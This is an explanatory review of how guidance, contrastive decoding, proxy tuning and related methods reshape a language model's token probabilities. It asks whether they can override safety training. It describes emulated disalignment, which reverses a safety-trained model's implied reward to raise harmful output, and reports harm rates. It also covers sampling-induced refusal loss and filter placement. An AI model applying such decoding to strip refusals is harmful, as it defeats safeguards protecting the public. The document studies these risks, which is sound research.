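# Can Contrastive and Guidance-Style Decoding Amplify Instructions Past Safety Training?

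## How safety training changes what a language model says

Guidance and contrastive decoding change what a language model writes without retraining it. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Decoding is the procedure that picks the next token from those probabilities. Guidance exaggerates the difference a prompt makes to the probabilities, so that an instruction with a weak effect on the text gets a stronger one. Contrastive decoding also exaggerates the difference between two sets of probabilities, but the two sets may also come from different models. Developers train most widely used models to decline harmful requests, and it is not obvious what happens when decoding exaggerates the effect of a prompt that conflicts with that training.

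Suppose a company runs an interactive crime story on a language model. Its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the user's message) tells the model to play a poisoner who never breaks character and answers whatever the detective asks. The model keeps slipping back into the voice of a polite assistant, so the company increases the system prompt's influence. A player then asks for a real poison recipe, a request the developer trained the model to refuse. Will the model still refuse, now that the system prompt favouring an answer has more weight?

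*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces an adjustable system prompt strength, α, where α = 0 is ordinary decoding. Dong and colleagues developed it because models trained as assistants struggle to play other roles. A model playing a six-year-old, for example, still gives the melting point of iron as 1,538°C. When they told Qwen-2.5-14B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), to imitate a weak maths student, it still solved 91% of a set of grade-school problems under ordinary decoding. At a higher prompt strength, it solved 11%. A prompt can therefore override at least one tendency that training instilled, getting sums right. However, none of the paper's five benchmarks measured harmful requests, so the results don't show whether refusals can be overridden in the same way. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that someone could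 misuse the method against safety guardrails.

### From scores to words

At each step the model's raw output is a list of logits, one score for every token it could write next. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the list into probabilities: it raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each result by the sum of them all. For a token *i* with logit *z*<sub>i</sub>,

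$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a user has asked for something harmful, and the reply can open with one of three tokens: "Sorry", "Sure" or "Here". Real vocabularies have many thousands of tokens, but three are enough to show how it works. The logits are invented.

| First token | Logit | Probability | Probability at temperature 2 | Probability if "Sure" gains 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
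| "Sorry" | 4 | 84.4% | 62.9% | 48.8% |
| "Sure" | 2 | 11.4% | 23.1% | 48.8% |
| "Here" | 1 | 4.2% | 14.0% | 2.4% |

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, here "Sorry". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so roughly one reply in six would open with one of the other two words. Temperature is a number that divides every logit before the softmax, and values above 1 flatten the probabilities, as the fourth column shows. Top-p, another common setting, discards the least likely tokens before the draw. The decoder adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next position based on all the text so far.

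Token probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. Adding ten to all three logits would change nothing, but each extra point between two tokens multiplies the odds between them by *e*. As the last column shows, adding two points to "Sure" is enough to erase a lead of 84% to 11%. Temperature rescales the gaps but keeps the order, so greedy decoding would still choose "Sorry" at any temperature. Guidance can change which token comes first because it raises some logits relative to others.

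### Base models, instruction-following models, safety-trained models

Training determines the logits, and developers do it in stages. A base model has learned only to continue text. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because the web contains lists of questions. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good responses, and usually on comparisons between better and worse responses, until it reliably does what a user asks. Safety training is a further stage in which the preferred response to a harmful request is to decline. In the three-token example, this stage raises the logit of "Sorry" on harmful requests, and ideally only on those. Over-refusal occurs when the logit also rises on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer process.

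A model can learn to follow instructions without learning to refuse many harmful ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an instruction-following model, complied with about 70% of the requests in a harmful benchmark. The reason is hard to know because the company has not disclosed how it trained the model. Such figures matter for every experiment on overriding safety training, because a decoding method has not overcome much if the model would have produced most of the harmful text without it.

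*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three forms of safety training on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B: imitating example responses, imitating reasoning that justifies a safety decision, and optimizing against preferences between responses. The method changed how the network computes a refusal internally, apart from any effect of the training data. None of the methods met all three of the paper's goals, which were refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits can correct. A result from one safety-trained model may therefore not hold for another, even one of the same size.

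Not all developers still train models simply to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI gave its o3 model refusal training but used "safe-completion" training for GPT-5 Thinking, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). The newer approach rewards the most helpful response that stays within safety limits, which may be a partial answer. This complicates measurement, because researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a response judged harmful, but some count refusals instead, and the two can diverge. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares both measures on Llama models after ordinary instruction training. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, because the models often gave safe answers that were not refusals. In the smallest model, the two measures often moved in opposite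 directions. A drop in refusals is therefore weak evidence of danger unless researchers also check whether the answers are harmful.

### Two learned tendencies in one set of numbers

The other half of the opening case is the system prompt. Operators use it to set a persona, supply context, restrict the topic and lay down content rules, and models are supposed to rank it above any conflicting message from the user. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that this precedence is "not directly programmed but learned". They added between one and twenty simple if-then rules to a text-adventure game's system prompt and checked whether models obeyed them. GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and the other models they tested followed a few rules reasonably well, but performance fell towards zero as the number grew, even though the rules did not conflict and nobody was attacking the models. Those models are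 nearly two years old and newer ones may well do better, but a system prompt still works by shifting probabilities, and sometimes it doesn't shift them far enough for the model to follow it.

Developers write down which instructions should take priority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither operators nor users can override, from defaults such as tone, which they can. Under these rules, the ban on helping with serious harm outranks the company's persona in the crime story, so the poisoner should decline. But OpenAI also describes the Model Spec as partly a target and acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match it, in part because training can never cover every situation. The ranking affects what a model says only to the extent that training has built it into the logits. The persona and the safety training both act on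 those logits, so amplifying one could in principle overwhelm the other.

### Refusal as a probability

Whether a language model refuses a harmful request can vary from one attempt to the next. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested this with 876 harmful requests on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model received every request twenty times, at four temperatures and with five random seeds, and another model labeled each response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, the responses to 18% to 28% of the requests did not all receive the same label.

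That figure probably overstates how often safety fails. A move from refusal to a hedged partial answer counts as a change, and some of the changes come from the labelling model, since 5% to 12% of requests changed label even under greedy decoding, where the text should barely vary. Instability also differed by topic. Larsen rated a request unstable if fewer than sixteen of its twenty responses shared a label, and by that measure 89% of the requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the fifteen about self-harm. These models almost always refuse requests that are clearly harmful, and their responses vary mostly where people might also disagree about whether an answer does harm.

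In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) took the prompts that seven open-weight models refused under greedy decoding and sampled new responses at temperature 2. On average, 91.9% of the refusals survived, with a low of about 84%. When they drew ten samples per prompt, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent response that was not a refusal. Some of these responses were corrected over-refusals, because the prompts included harmless ones written to look suspicious. Random sampling alone was enough to lose some refusals, without changing the prompt, the model or the ranking of tokens by probability at each step.

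### Filters are separate systems

A refusal in a commercial product may come from something other than the model's training. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three cases. The model can write a refusal itself, as ordinary text. A classifier (a program trained to recognize prohibited content) can stop a response while it is being generated. The service can also reject input that fails a validation check and return an error code.

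Classifiers of this kind have their own training and thresholds. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a first stage screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a second stage that uses more compute. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. It is not fully separate from the model, because the first stage reads the internal activations the model computes as it writes, but a provider can add or remove the system without retraining the model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that classifiers check every user request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and that a different Claude model may answer a blocked request. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to approved customers, had the same capabilities as Fable 5 but not those classifiers, according to Anthropic's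 *Migration guide*.

In the crime story, the recipe could therefore be stopped in two places, by the model's safety training or by an output filter. Turning up the system prompt changes the model's probabilities, but a filter would still examine the resulting text. Dong and colleagues make this point in defence of their method. It holds only where somebody runs a filter, and a person who downloads a model's weights gets the safety training but no filter.

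### Who can change the decoding

Someone running an open-weight model on their own hardware can see every logit and do any arithmetic on the logits before picking a token. A provider can do the same with its own models, including closed ones. A customer who uses a model through an API, the interface for sending software requests to a provider, gets a few settings at most. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference lists temperature, top-p and a bias on chosen tokens, though support varies by model, and the API returns probabilities for at most the twenty most likely tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs customers to omit temperature and top-p. Guidance needs the full set of logits under two conditions, so Dong and colleagues tested their method only on open-weight models, as most researchers in this area do. The company in the crime story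 would have to run its own model or rent one from a provider that offered guidance as a setting.

### Three views

Researchers who accept all of this still disagree about what it implies for decoding. Some think decoding can undo safety training, because anyone who controls how logits are turned into words can make a refusal less likely than its alternatives without changing the model's parameters. Others think guidance only strengthens the effect a prompt already has, so it produces a harmful answer only when the prompt was already making one more likely. A third group thinks the same methods make models safer, because they can also amplify the difference between a cautious reply and a careless one.

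## How guidance, contrastive decoding and proxy tuning work

All three views concern the same piece of arithmetic. Before each token, the decoder computes two lists of logits instead of one. It subtracts the second list from the first, multiplies the difference by a chosen number and adds the result back to the first list:

$$z_{\text{guided}} = z_1 + \alpha\,(z_1 - z_2)$$

The first list, $z_1$, comes from the condition to strengthen, such as a model with a particular prompt. The second, $z_2$, comes from a condition to compare it with, such as the same model without the prompt. Together they form the contrast pair, and α is the strength. When α = 0, the second list drops out and decoding is ordinary. Many papers write the formula in expanded form, as $(1+\alpha)z_1 - \alpha z_2$.

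The formula is perhaps easier to read in probabilities:

$$p_{\text{guided}} \propto p_1 \left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If the prompt makes a token twice as likely, the decoder multiplies that token's probability by 2 at α = 1 and by 8 at α = 3, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. If the prompt changes no token's probability, the ratio is 1 for every token and α has no effect. Some papers use log probabilities instead of logits, which gives the same result because the two differ at each position only by a constant that the softmax cancels.

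### A formal greeting

Suppose an email assistant, instructed to write formally, is about to produce the first word of a message. The logits below are invented. The cutoff in the last two columns removes any word whose probability under ordinary decoding is less than a tenth of the top word's.

| First word | Logit with the instruction | Logit without it | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 3 | α = 1, with cutoff | α = 3, with cutoff |
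|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hi" | 4 | 5 | 66.5% | 20.6% | 0.02% | 21.2% | 0.1% |
| "Hello" | 3 | 3 | 24.5% | 20.6% | 0.2% | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| "Dear" | 2 | 0 | 9.0% | 56.0% | 26.8% | 57.6% | 99.2% |
| "Pursuant" | −3 | −7 | 0.06% | 2.8% | 73.0% | 0% | 0% |

At α = 0, the instruction already raises the probability of "Dear" from 0.6% to 9%, but "Hi" is still much more likely. At α = 1, "Dear" becomes the most likely opening. At α = 3, the most likely opening is "Pursuant", which almost nobody uses to start an email. The instruction raised its logit by four points, compared with two for "Dear", and guidance multiplies the change regardless of how unlikely the word was to begin with.

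A plausibility cutoff prevents this. At α = 0 it would remove only "Pursuant", which has a 0.06% probability, and at α = 3 it leaves "Dear" as the near-certain choice. The cutoff also limits what guidance can do. "Dear" passes because its 9.0% probability is just above the 6.65% threshold, and no guidance strength could have produced it if the cutoff had been slightly stricter.

### Contrasting two prompts

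Guidance began in image generation. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps, usually conditioned on a label or description. Earlier researchers had strengthened the label's influence with a separate image classifier, which they had to train on noisy pictures. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) removed the need for the classifier by randomly hiding the label during training, so that one network learned to estimate the noise with and without it. The method then combines the two estimates as (1 + *w*) times the estimate with the label minus *w* times the estimate without it, so the paper's *w* is α.

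The name "classifier-free" is a little misleading, because the ratio in the formula acts as a classifier. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt})}{p(\text{output})} = \frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \text{output})}{p(\text{prompt})}$$

The decoder therefore favours outputs from which a reader could easily guess the prompt. This holds for ideal probabilities, but Ho and Salimans caution that a real network's estimates need not match any actual classifier.

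On small ImageNet pictures, raising *w* from 0 to 4 increased the Inception score, which rewards pictures that a classifier recognizes with confidence, from 54 to 260. FID, which compares the whole set of generated pictures with real ones and is better when lower, improved from 1.8 to 1.55 at *w* = 0.1 and then worsened to 26 as *w* rose further. Strong guidance gave recognizable pictures that were too much alike and often had oversaturated colours. *Generative Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off between variety and a closer match to the condition. Its weight, λ, uses a different scale, on which zero means ignoring the condition, so strength figures from different papers are easy to misread.

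Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, moved the method to text. An image model needs special training before it can work without its label, but a language model can simply run without the prompt. Sanchez and colleagues start from the unprompted logits and take a step of size γ towards the prompted ones:

$$z_2 + \gamma\,(z_1 - z_2) = z_1 + (\gamma - 1)(z_1 - z_2)$$

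The right-hand side is the shared formula with α = γ − 1. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary decoding, and at γ = 0 the prompt has no effect.

Sanchez and colleagues tested GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models on nine standard benchmarks at γ = 1.5 (α = 0.5). The largest gains came on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. LLaMA-7B rose from 73.6% to 81.3%, ahead of the 77.9% that PaLM, about 77 times its size, had scored with ordinary decoding. On TriviaQA, however, LLaMA-7B fell from 56.0% to 52.7%, and nearly every model got worse at WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The team could not explain the exceptions.

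Higher guidance strengths hurt performance. On Python exercises, a 350-million-parameter code model solved 11.0% of problems on the first attempt with ordinary decoding, 11.8% at γ = 1.1 and 8.6% at γ = 2. With a hundred attempts per problem, its success rate fell from 22.0% with ordinary decoding to 17.6% at γ = 2, because the attempts had become more alike. These results are from 2023, on models that were small even then, but the image results also showed a modest gain followed by a decline.

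The experiment closest to the crime story used a negative prompt, so $z_2$ came from a prompt to steer away from rather than from no prompt. Sanchez and colleagues took a chatbot, GPT4All-J, and contrasted an edited system prompt, such as one asking for a sad response, with the default one. Volunteers compared guided and ordinary responses blind. At γ = 3, they judged that the guided response followed the system prompt better 75% of the time, with no loss of relevance to the user's message. Relevance declined from γ = 4 upward. Dong and colleagues' system prompt strength belongs to the same family of methods. Sanchez and colleagues did not try prompts aimed at overriding safety training, but they called for benchmarks to test for such misuse.

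*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduced context-aware decoding, which applies the formula to documents. $z_1$ comes from the model given a document and a question, and $z_2$ from the same model given only the question. The method was meant to fix a common failure, in which a model ignores the document and answers from memory. For example, LLaMA was given a text saying that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answered that the country had won twice.

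One test replaced the correct answer in each question's source document with a random name, so a model could score only by answering from the document instead of its training. LLaMA-30B gave the document's answer 9.6% of the time under ordinary decoding and 37.7% at α = 1. In a second test, the prompt asked for a familiar proverb with an unfamiliar ending, and the same model's score rose from 25.8% to 50.6%. Across a family of OPT models, the gain on both tests grew with model size, which suggests that larger models relied more on what they had learned in training.

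In these tests, a prompt did override something the model had learned in training, but even with guidance, LLaMA-30B failed to follow the altered document in more than 60% of cases. A remembered fact may also be easier to displace than a refusal that developers deliberately trained. The instruction-trained FLAN-T5 models, which already followed the altered documents more than 70% of the time, gained only two to four points from guidance and lost one to three points on the same kind of question with unaltered documents. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) are among the papers still revising the method.

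### Contrasting two models

The two lists can also come from different models that read the same text. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) pairs a large model, the "expert", with a small one from the same family, the "amateur". Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do, so a token that gets a much higher probability from the large model than from the small one is less likely to be part of either failure.

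Li and colleagues rank tokens by $z_1 - z_2$ alone, without adding the difference to $z_1$. This is what the shared formula approaches as α grows very large, and at that extreme the decoder can't do without a cutoff. In one of their examples, OPT-13B gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of three in a billion. The small model gave it a probability tens of thousands of times lower still, so "NetMessage" had the highest contrast of all, well above the correct continuation, "1961". Their cutoff keeps only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability under the large model. (They call this fraction α, which has nothing to do with strength.)

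The cutoff also keeps the contrast from overriding easy predictions. After "unic", both models give about 99% probability to the token that completes "unicorn". The difference between them is therefore close to zero, and on contrast alone the correct token would score below bad ones. With the cutoff, it is the only candidate left. More generally, when the large model gives one token more than about 91% probability, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so the contrast can't affect the choice. Guidance with such a cutoff can therefore change the choice only when the model's probability is less concentrated on one token.

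Human raters judged text from contrastive decoding more coherent than text from top-p sampling 2.6 times as often as the reverse, averaged over news, encyclopedia and story text. The expert models, GPT-2 XL and OPT-13B, had no safety training.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, had earlier used a pair of models to change the character of a third. They trained one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic internet comments (the expert) and another on toxic comments (the anti-expert), then added the difference to the logits $z_0$ of an unmodified GPT-2:

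$$z_{\text{guided}} = z_0 + \alpha\,(z_{\text{expert}} - z_{\text{anti-expert}})$$

If the unmodified model also serves as the expert, the DExperts formula becomes exactly the shared formula. DExperts tested this version too, generating 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts and using an automatic classifier to measure how often at least one was toxic. The rate was 52% for plain GPT-2, 19% with only the anti-expert and 13% with both models at the same size. The two-model version also produced more fluent text, probably because the expert and anti-expert had both learned from internet comments, so their difference reflected toxicity more than style. DExperts discards the unmodified model's unlikely tokens before adding the difference, for the same reason that Li and colleagues need a cutoff.

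The sign of α sets the direction of steering. Liu and colleagues trained a second pair of models on positive and negative film reviews and used it on prompts that plain GPT-2 continued positively half the time. With the same models and code, 94% of the continuations were positive at α = 3.2 and 4% at α = −3.2. Steering against a prompt's own tendency was harder. On prompts that plain GPT-2 never continued positively, the same pair raised the share of positive continuations to 36%.

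Proxy tuning uses a pair of models to imitate training. Tuning a very large model is expensive, and a company may keep its weights private. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, instead took a small model in tuned and untuned versions and added the difference to a large untuned model:

$$z_{\text{guided}} = z_{\text{large, untuned}} + (z_{\text{small, tuned}} - z_{\text{small, untuned}})$$

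This is the DExperts formula with α = 1. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues had proposed the same combination the year before, under the name emulated fine-tuning, in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023).

With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models as the pair, proxy tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned Llama-2-70B and Meta's tuned version, averaged over five measures, but results varied widely between measures. On grade-school maths, the untuned model scored 9.6%, the proxy-tuned one 32.0% and Meta's 51.8%, so proxy tuning closed only about half the gap. On a test in which the model should decline to continue a list of hateful statements, toxic output fell from 67% to zero, the same as for Meta's version. Refusing to continue a hateful list seems to transfer from a small model to a large one more easily than mathematical skill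 does. Tuning had taught the small model to refuse such requests, and that change was part of the difference that Liu and colleagues added.

### What each method needs

| Method | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | Decoder adds the difference to | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | Model with the prompt | Same model without it, or with a negative prompt | $z_1$ | Logits of one model, run twice per token |
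| Context-aware decoding | Model with document and question | Same model with the question only | $z_1$ | Logits of one model, run twice per token |
| Contrastive decoding | Large model | Small model | Nothing (it ranks by the difference) | Logits of two models |
| DExperts | Model tuned on wanted text | Model tuned on unwanted text | A third model | Logits of three models |
| Proxy tuning, emulated fine-tuning | Small tuned model | Small untuned model | Large untuned model | Logits of three models |

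DExperts and proxy tuning don't need access to the weights of the model they steer, and a partial list of its token probabilities can be enough. Liu and colleagues steered a version of GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, which at the time returned the hundred most likely tokens, and cut the toxicity rate from 52% to 11%. The proxy-tuning paper used only the top five log probabilities from GPT-3.5 to improve its answers about recent events. The decoder can reorder the listed tokens but can't add others, so a short list has much the same effect as a strict cutoff.

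The models in a contrast must also use the same token vocabulary, because their logits are subtracted token by token. This used to limit most experiments to models from one family. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) found an efficient way to convert a model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte, the unit computers use to store characters. All models share the same bytes, so proxy tuning can now combine models with different vocabularies, although generating text byte by byte is slower.

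Activation steering also changes behaviour without retraining, but it does so by adding a vector to the model's internal state while the model runs. The later layers then compute the logits from the altered state. This requires access to the model's internals, and output probabilities are not enough. Guidance alters only the logits, so its effect on each token is easy to calculate in advance, as in the greeting example. With activation steering, the effect on the logits depends on everything the later layers do with the change. Liu and colleagues compared DExperts with PPLM, an earlier, similar method to activation steering that uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the internal state at every step. PPLM left the toxicity rate at 52% and was so slow that they ran it on only a tenth of the prompts. However, this is one early method on GPT-2 and a poor guide to what later steering methods can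 do.

### Why the difference between two models acts as a reward

The difference has a more exact meaning when the contrast pair is a tuned model and its base model, because it then behaves like a score for how much the training favoured each answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the argument for this, starting from a common way of training on human preferences.

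Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, let π be the tuned model's probability, and let *r*(*x*, *y*) be a reward that is higher for better answers. Training looks for the π that earns the most reward without moving too far from the original model:

$$\max_\pi \; \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

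The second term is a penalty for drifting, and β sets its size. The best solution takes the original probabilities and multiplies each by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *Z*(*x*) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, substitute $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$ into the first expression. The $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ terms cancel and leave

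$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and equals zero only when the two are the same. So π = π* is optimal.

The substitution is also the result that matters here. It expresses the reward through the two models:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

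The last term depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so it cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt, leaving the log-ratio of the tuned model to the original. Rafailov and colleagues used this to train models on preference data without building a separate reward model. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that the equation also implies a reward for any tuned model and its base. Optimizing the base for that reward would have produced the tuned model, even if the developer only trained on example responses. This implied reward is the log-ratio, and it describes what the training did, which may differ from what the developer intended.

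Putting the implied reward into the shared formula shows what strength means for such a pair. With the tuned model as $z_1$ and its base as $z_2$,

$$\pi_{\text{guided}} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{\,(1+\alpha)\, r/\beta}$$

At α = 1, the reward counts double, as if the developer had trained with half the penalty for drifting from the base model. At α = −1, the reward has no effect and the result is the base model. Below −1, the reward's sign flips, so answers that training encouraged become less likely than they were in the base model.

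The implied reward covers everything that tuning changed, including tone, layout and refusals, and the log-ratio alone doesn't separate them. Mitchell and colleagues addressed this by training two small Llama 2 models, one only on preferences about helpfulness and one only on preferences about harm. They then mixed the two implied rewards during decoding, using a single number to set the balance without further training. As they shifted the balance towards helpfulness, GPT-4 rated the answers as more helpful but also rated a larger share of them as harmful, and this trade-off followed a smooth curve.

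The formula is exact only when applied to whole answers, which would require weighing every possible answer to the prompt against every other, and there are far too many. The decoder instead applies it to one token at a time and rescales the probabilities at each position, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as an approximation. The results can differ a good deal from the exact calculation, because token-by-token guidance responds only to differences at the current position and ignores where a word is likely to lead. Suppose a tuned model and its base both open with "Yes" half the time and "Well" half the time. After "Yes", the tuned model adds a polite phrase in half of its answers and the base model in a tenth. After "Well", the two models behave identically. At α = 1, the exact calculation opens with "Yes" about 74% of the time, because "Yes" is the only way to reach the polite phrase.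 Token-by-token decoding leaves it at 50%, because the models don't differ at the first word.

### Guidance helps some prompts and harms others

The gains reported so far are averages over many prompts, but Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, looked at prompts individually. They applied the same guidance formula to masked diffusion language models, which start from a row of blank positions and fill them in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. They tested LLaDA-8B on 13 tasks, such as including certain keywords, reaching a set length or avoiding commas. Each task had 200 prompts, and they generated 24 responses to every prompt at each of nine guidance strengths from 0 to 4.

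Depending on the task, between 27.5% and 93% of the prompts needed guidance to succeed reliably, and up to 54% succeeded without it. Guidance reduced success on 0.5% to 29% of the prompts, which Zhou and colleagues call "harmful" only because guidance made the model worse at the task. In the task with the most such prompts, the model had to use a keyword a given number of times. Its average success rate was 84% without guidance, 98% at α = 1 and 84% again at α = 4. The average at α = 1 makes guidance look close to ideal for this task, but higher strengths hurt more than a quarter of the prompts.

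Zhou and colleagues also derived a condition for when a small amount of guidance helps at a given step. It helps if the tokens whose logits it raises tend to lead to success more often than the other tokens, and hurts if they tend to do so less often. If the logit changes are unrelated to success, a small increase in guidance strength doesn't affect the outcome. Guidance can therefore change the probabilities a lot without making the response more likely to do what the prompt asked.

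Where guidance did help, most of the benefit came early. For each prompt, Zhou and colleagues estimated the earliest point at which they could switch guidance off without losing much, then let the model finish without it. On all 13 tasks, the success rate was either higher than with full guidance or at most three percentage points lower. On the keyword, length and sentiment tasks, more than half of the positions were typically still blank at the switch. But a diffusion model can fill its positions in any order, so "early" here doesn't mean the first words of the response. It would take a separate test to show whether the benefit also comes early in models that write from left to right.

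## The case that decoding can undo safety training

Safety training changes a model's probabilities, and whoever controls decoding can change them again. If training made "Sorry" twenty times more likely relative to "Sure" after a harmful request, a decoder can restore the original odds by dividing by twenty. This is the basic argument that decoding can undo safety training. Some people go further and argue that better safety training makes the problem worse, because more training increases the difference between the safety-trained model and its base model. Whoever controls decoding can use that difference to work out which tokens to raise and which to lower.

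In the three-token example, suppose the base model gives "Sorry", "Sure" and "Here" logits of 1, 2 and 1 after the harmful request, and safety training raises "Sorry" to 4, as in the original table. Subtracting those three points restores the base model's logits. Subtracting them again produces a model that refuses less than the base model. In the last two columns, harder training adds five points to "Sorry" instead of three.

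| First token | Base model | Safety-trained | Reversed past the base | Trained harder | Trained harder, then reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 21.2% | 84.4% | 1.3% | 97.6% | 0.2% |
| "Sure" | 57.6% | 11.4% | 72.1% | 1.8% | 73.0% |
| "Here" | 21.2% | 4.2% | 26.5% | 0.7% | 26.8% |

After the reversal, the model that had refused most often refuses least often. But the extra training adds only about one percentage point to the reversal's effect, because the weaker version had already removed nearly all the refusals. Any further harm would have to come from a preference for harmful answers over harmless ones, and only an experiment can show whether the difference between two models contains such a preference.

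The same logic applies outside safety. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) studies models whose developers have removed some of the training data, so that the new version never learned from it. Someone who has both the old and new versions can extract the removed data more effectively by exaggerating the difference between them, because that difference reflects what was removed.

### Reversing the implied reward

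Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a method on this idea in *Emulated Disalignment*. The method relies on the implied reward, which for a safety-trained model should be high for safe answers and low for harmful ones. When Zhou and colleagues scored safe and harmful answers to the same harmful questions, the safe answers tended to score higher in every model family they tried.

Training the base model to minimize this reward, with the usual penalty for drifting, would produce a model that prefers whatever safety training discouraged. A decoder can compute that model's probabilities without the training, because the formula for the optimal solution expresses them in terms of the two existing models. In the shared formula, $z_1$ comes from the base model and $z_2$ from the safety-trained model. At α = 0 the output is the base model's, and increasing α pushes it further from what safety training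 favored.

Zhou and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter models from four 2023 families (Llama-1, Llama-2, Mistral and Alpaca). They took 200 harmless and 200 harmful queries from each of three public datasets and generated responses with five random seeds. They labelled the responses with two automatic classifiers, OpenAI's moderation tool, which reads only the response, and Meta's Llama Guard, which also reads the query. The base model had a system prompt telling it to be malicious, and the table compares the method with ordinary decoding from that same prompted model. Each figure is the percentage of responses judged harmful, averaged over all queries and both classifiers.

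| Family | Safety-trained model, malicious prompt | Base model, malicious prompt | Emulated disalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 5.5 | 19.5 | 32.0 |
| Llama-2 | 2.1 | 21.3 | 37.0 |
| Mistral | 11.1 | 15.3 | 27.0 |
| Alpaca | 9.0 | 27.4 | 57.6 |

Zhou and colleagues describe this as doubling the base models' harmfulness, though only Alpaca's rate doubled and the others rose by 64% to 76%. These are still large increases for a method that involves no training. Contrasting two prompts on the base model alone raised the rates less, so the safety-trained model contributed to the increase.

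The averages combine harmful responses to harmful queries with harmful responses to harmless ones. For Llama-2, as judged by Llama Guard, the harmful rate rose from 39% to 53% on harmful queries and from 9% to 29% on harmless queries, so more than half of the overall increase came from harmless queries. In one sample, the model answered a question about why Americans eat turkey at Thanksgiving with a hateful rant. Zhou and colleagues explain that the malicious prompt tends to produce a few harmful words early on, even when the query is innocent. The model then continues from those words, and the contrast makes the continuation more harmful.

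A hateful rant is harmful, but it wouldn't help anyone commit a crime. The output is probably limited in this way because the implied reward also covers politeness, relevance and helpfulness, which the method reverses too. According to Zhou and colleagues, the Mistral model depended on a system prompt to reinforce its safety, so much of the difference between it and its base must have come from ordinary assistant training. They acknowledge that, in principle, reversing the reward on ordinary queries mainly makes a model less helpful. Someone who wanted competent help with something dangerous would also get a less helpful model.

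### Do safer models become more harmful when reversed?

The four families differ in many ways besides safety, so comparing them can't show whether stronger safety training makes reversal worse. To test this, Zhou and colleagues tuned one base model on Anthropic's preference data, then used the same data to train seven safer versions, each with a weaker penalty for drifting from the base and therefore a stronger pull towards safe answers. They reversed every version at five strengths. For comparison, they trained seven models directly to prefer the harmful answers. A separate reward model scored the safety of each response to a harmful query.

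Over most of the range, safer models had more harmful reversals. The reversals were also more harmful than the models trained directly for harm, a result Zhou and colleagues had not expected from a token-by-token approximation.

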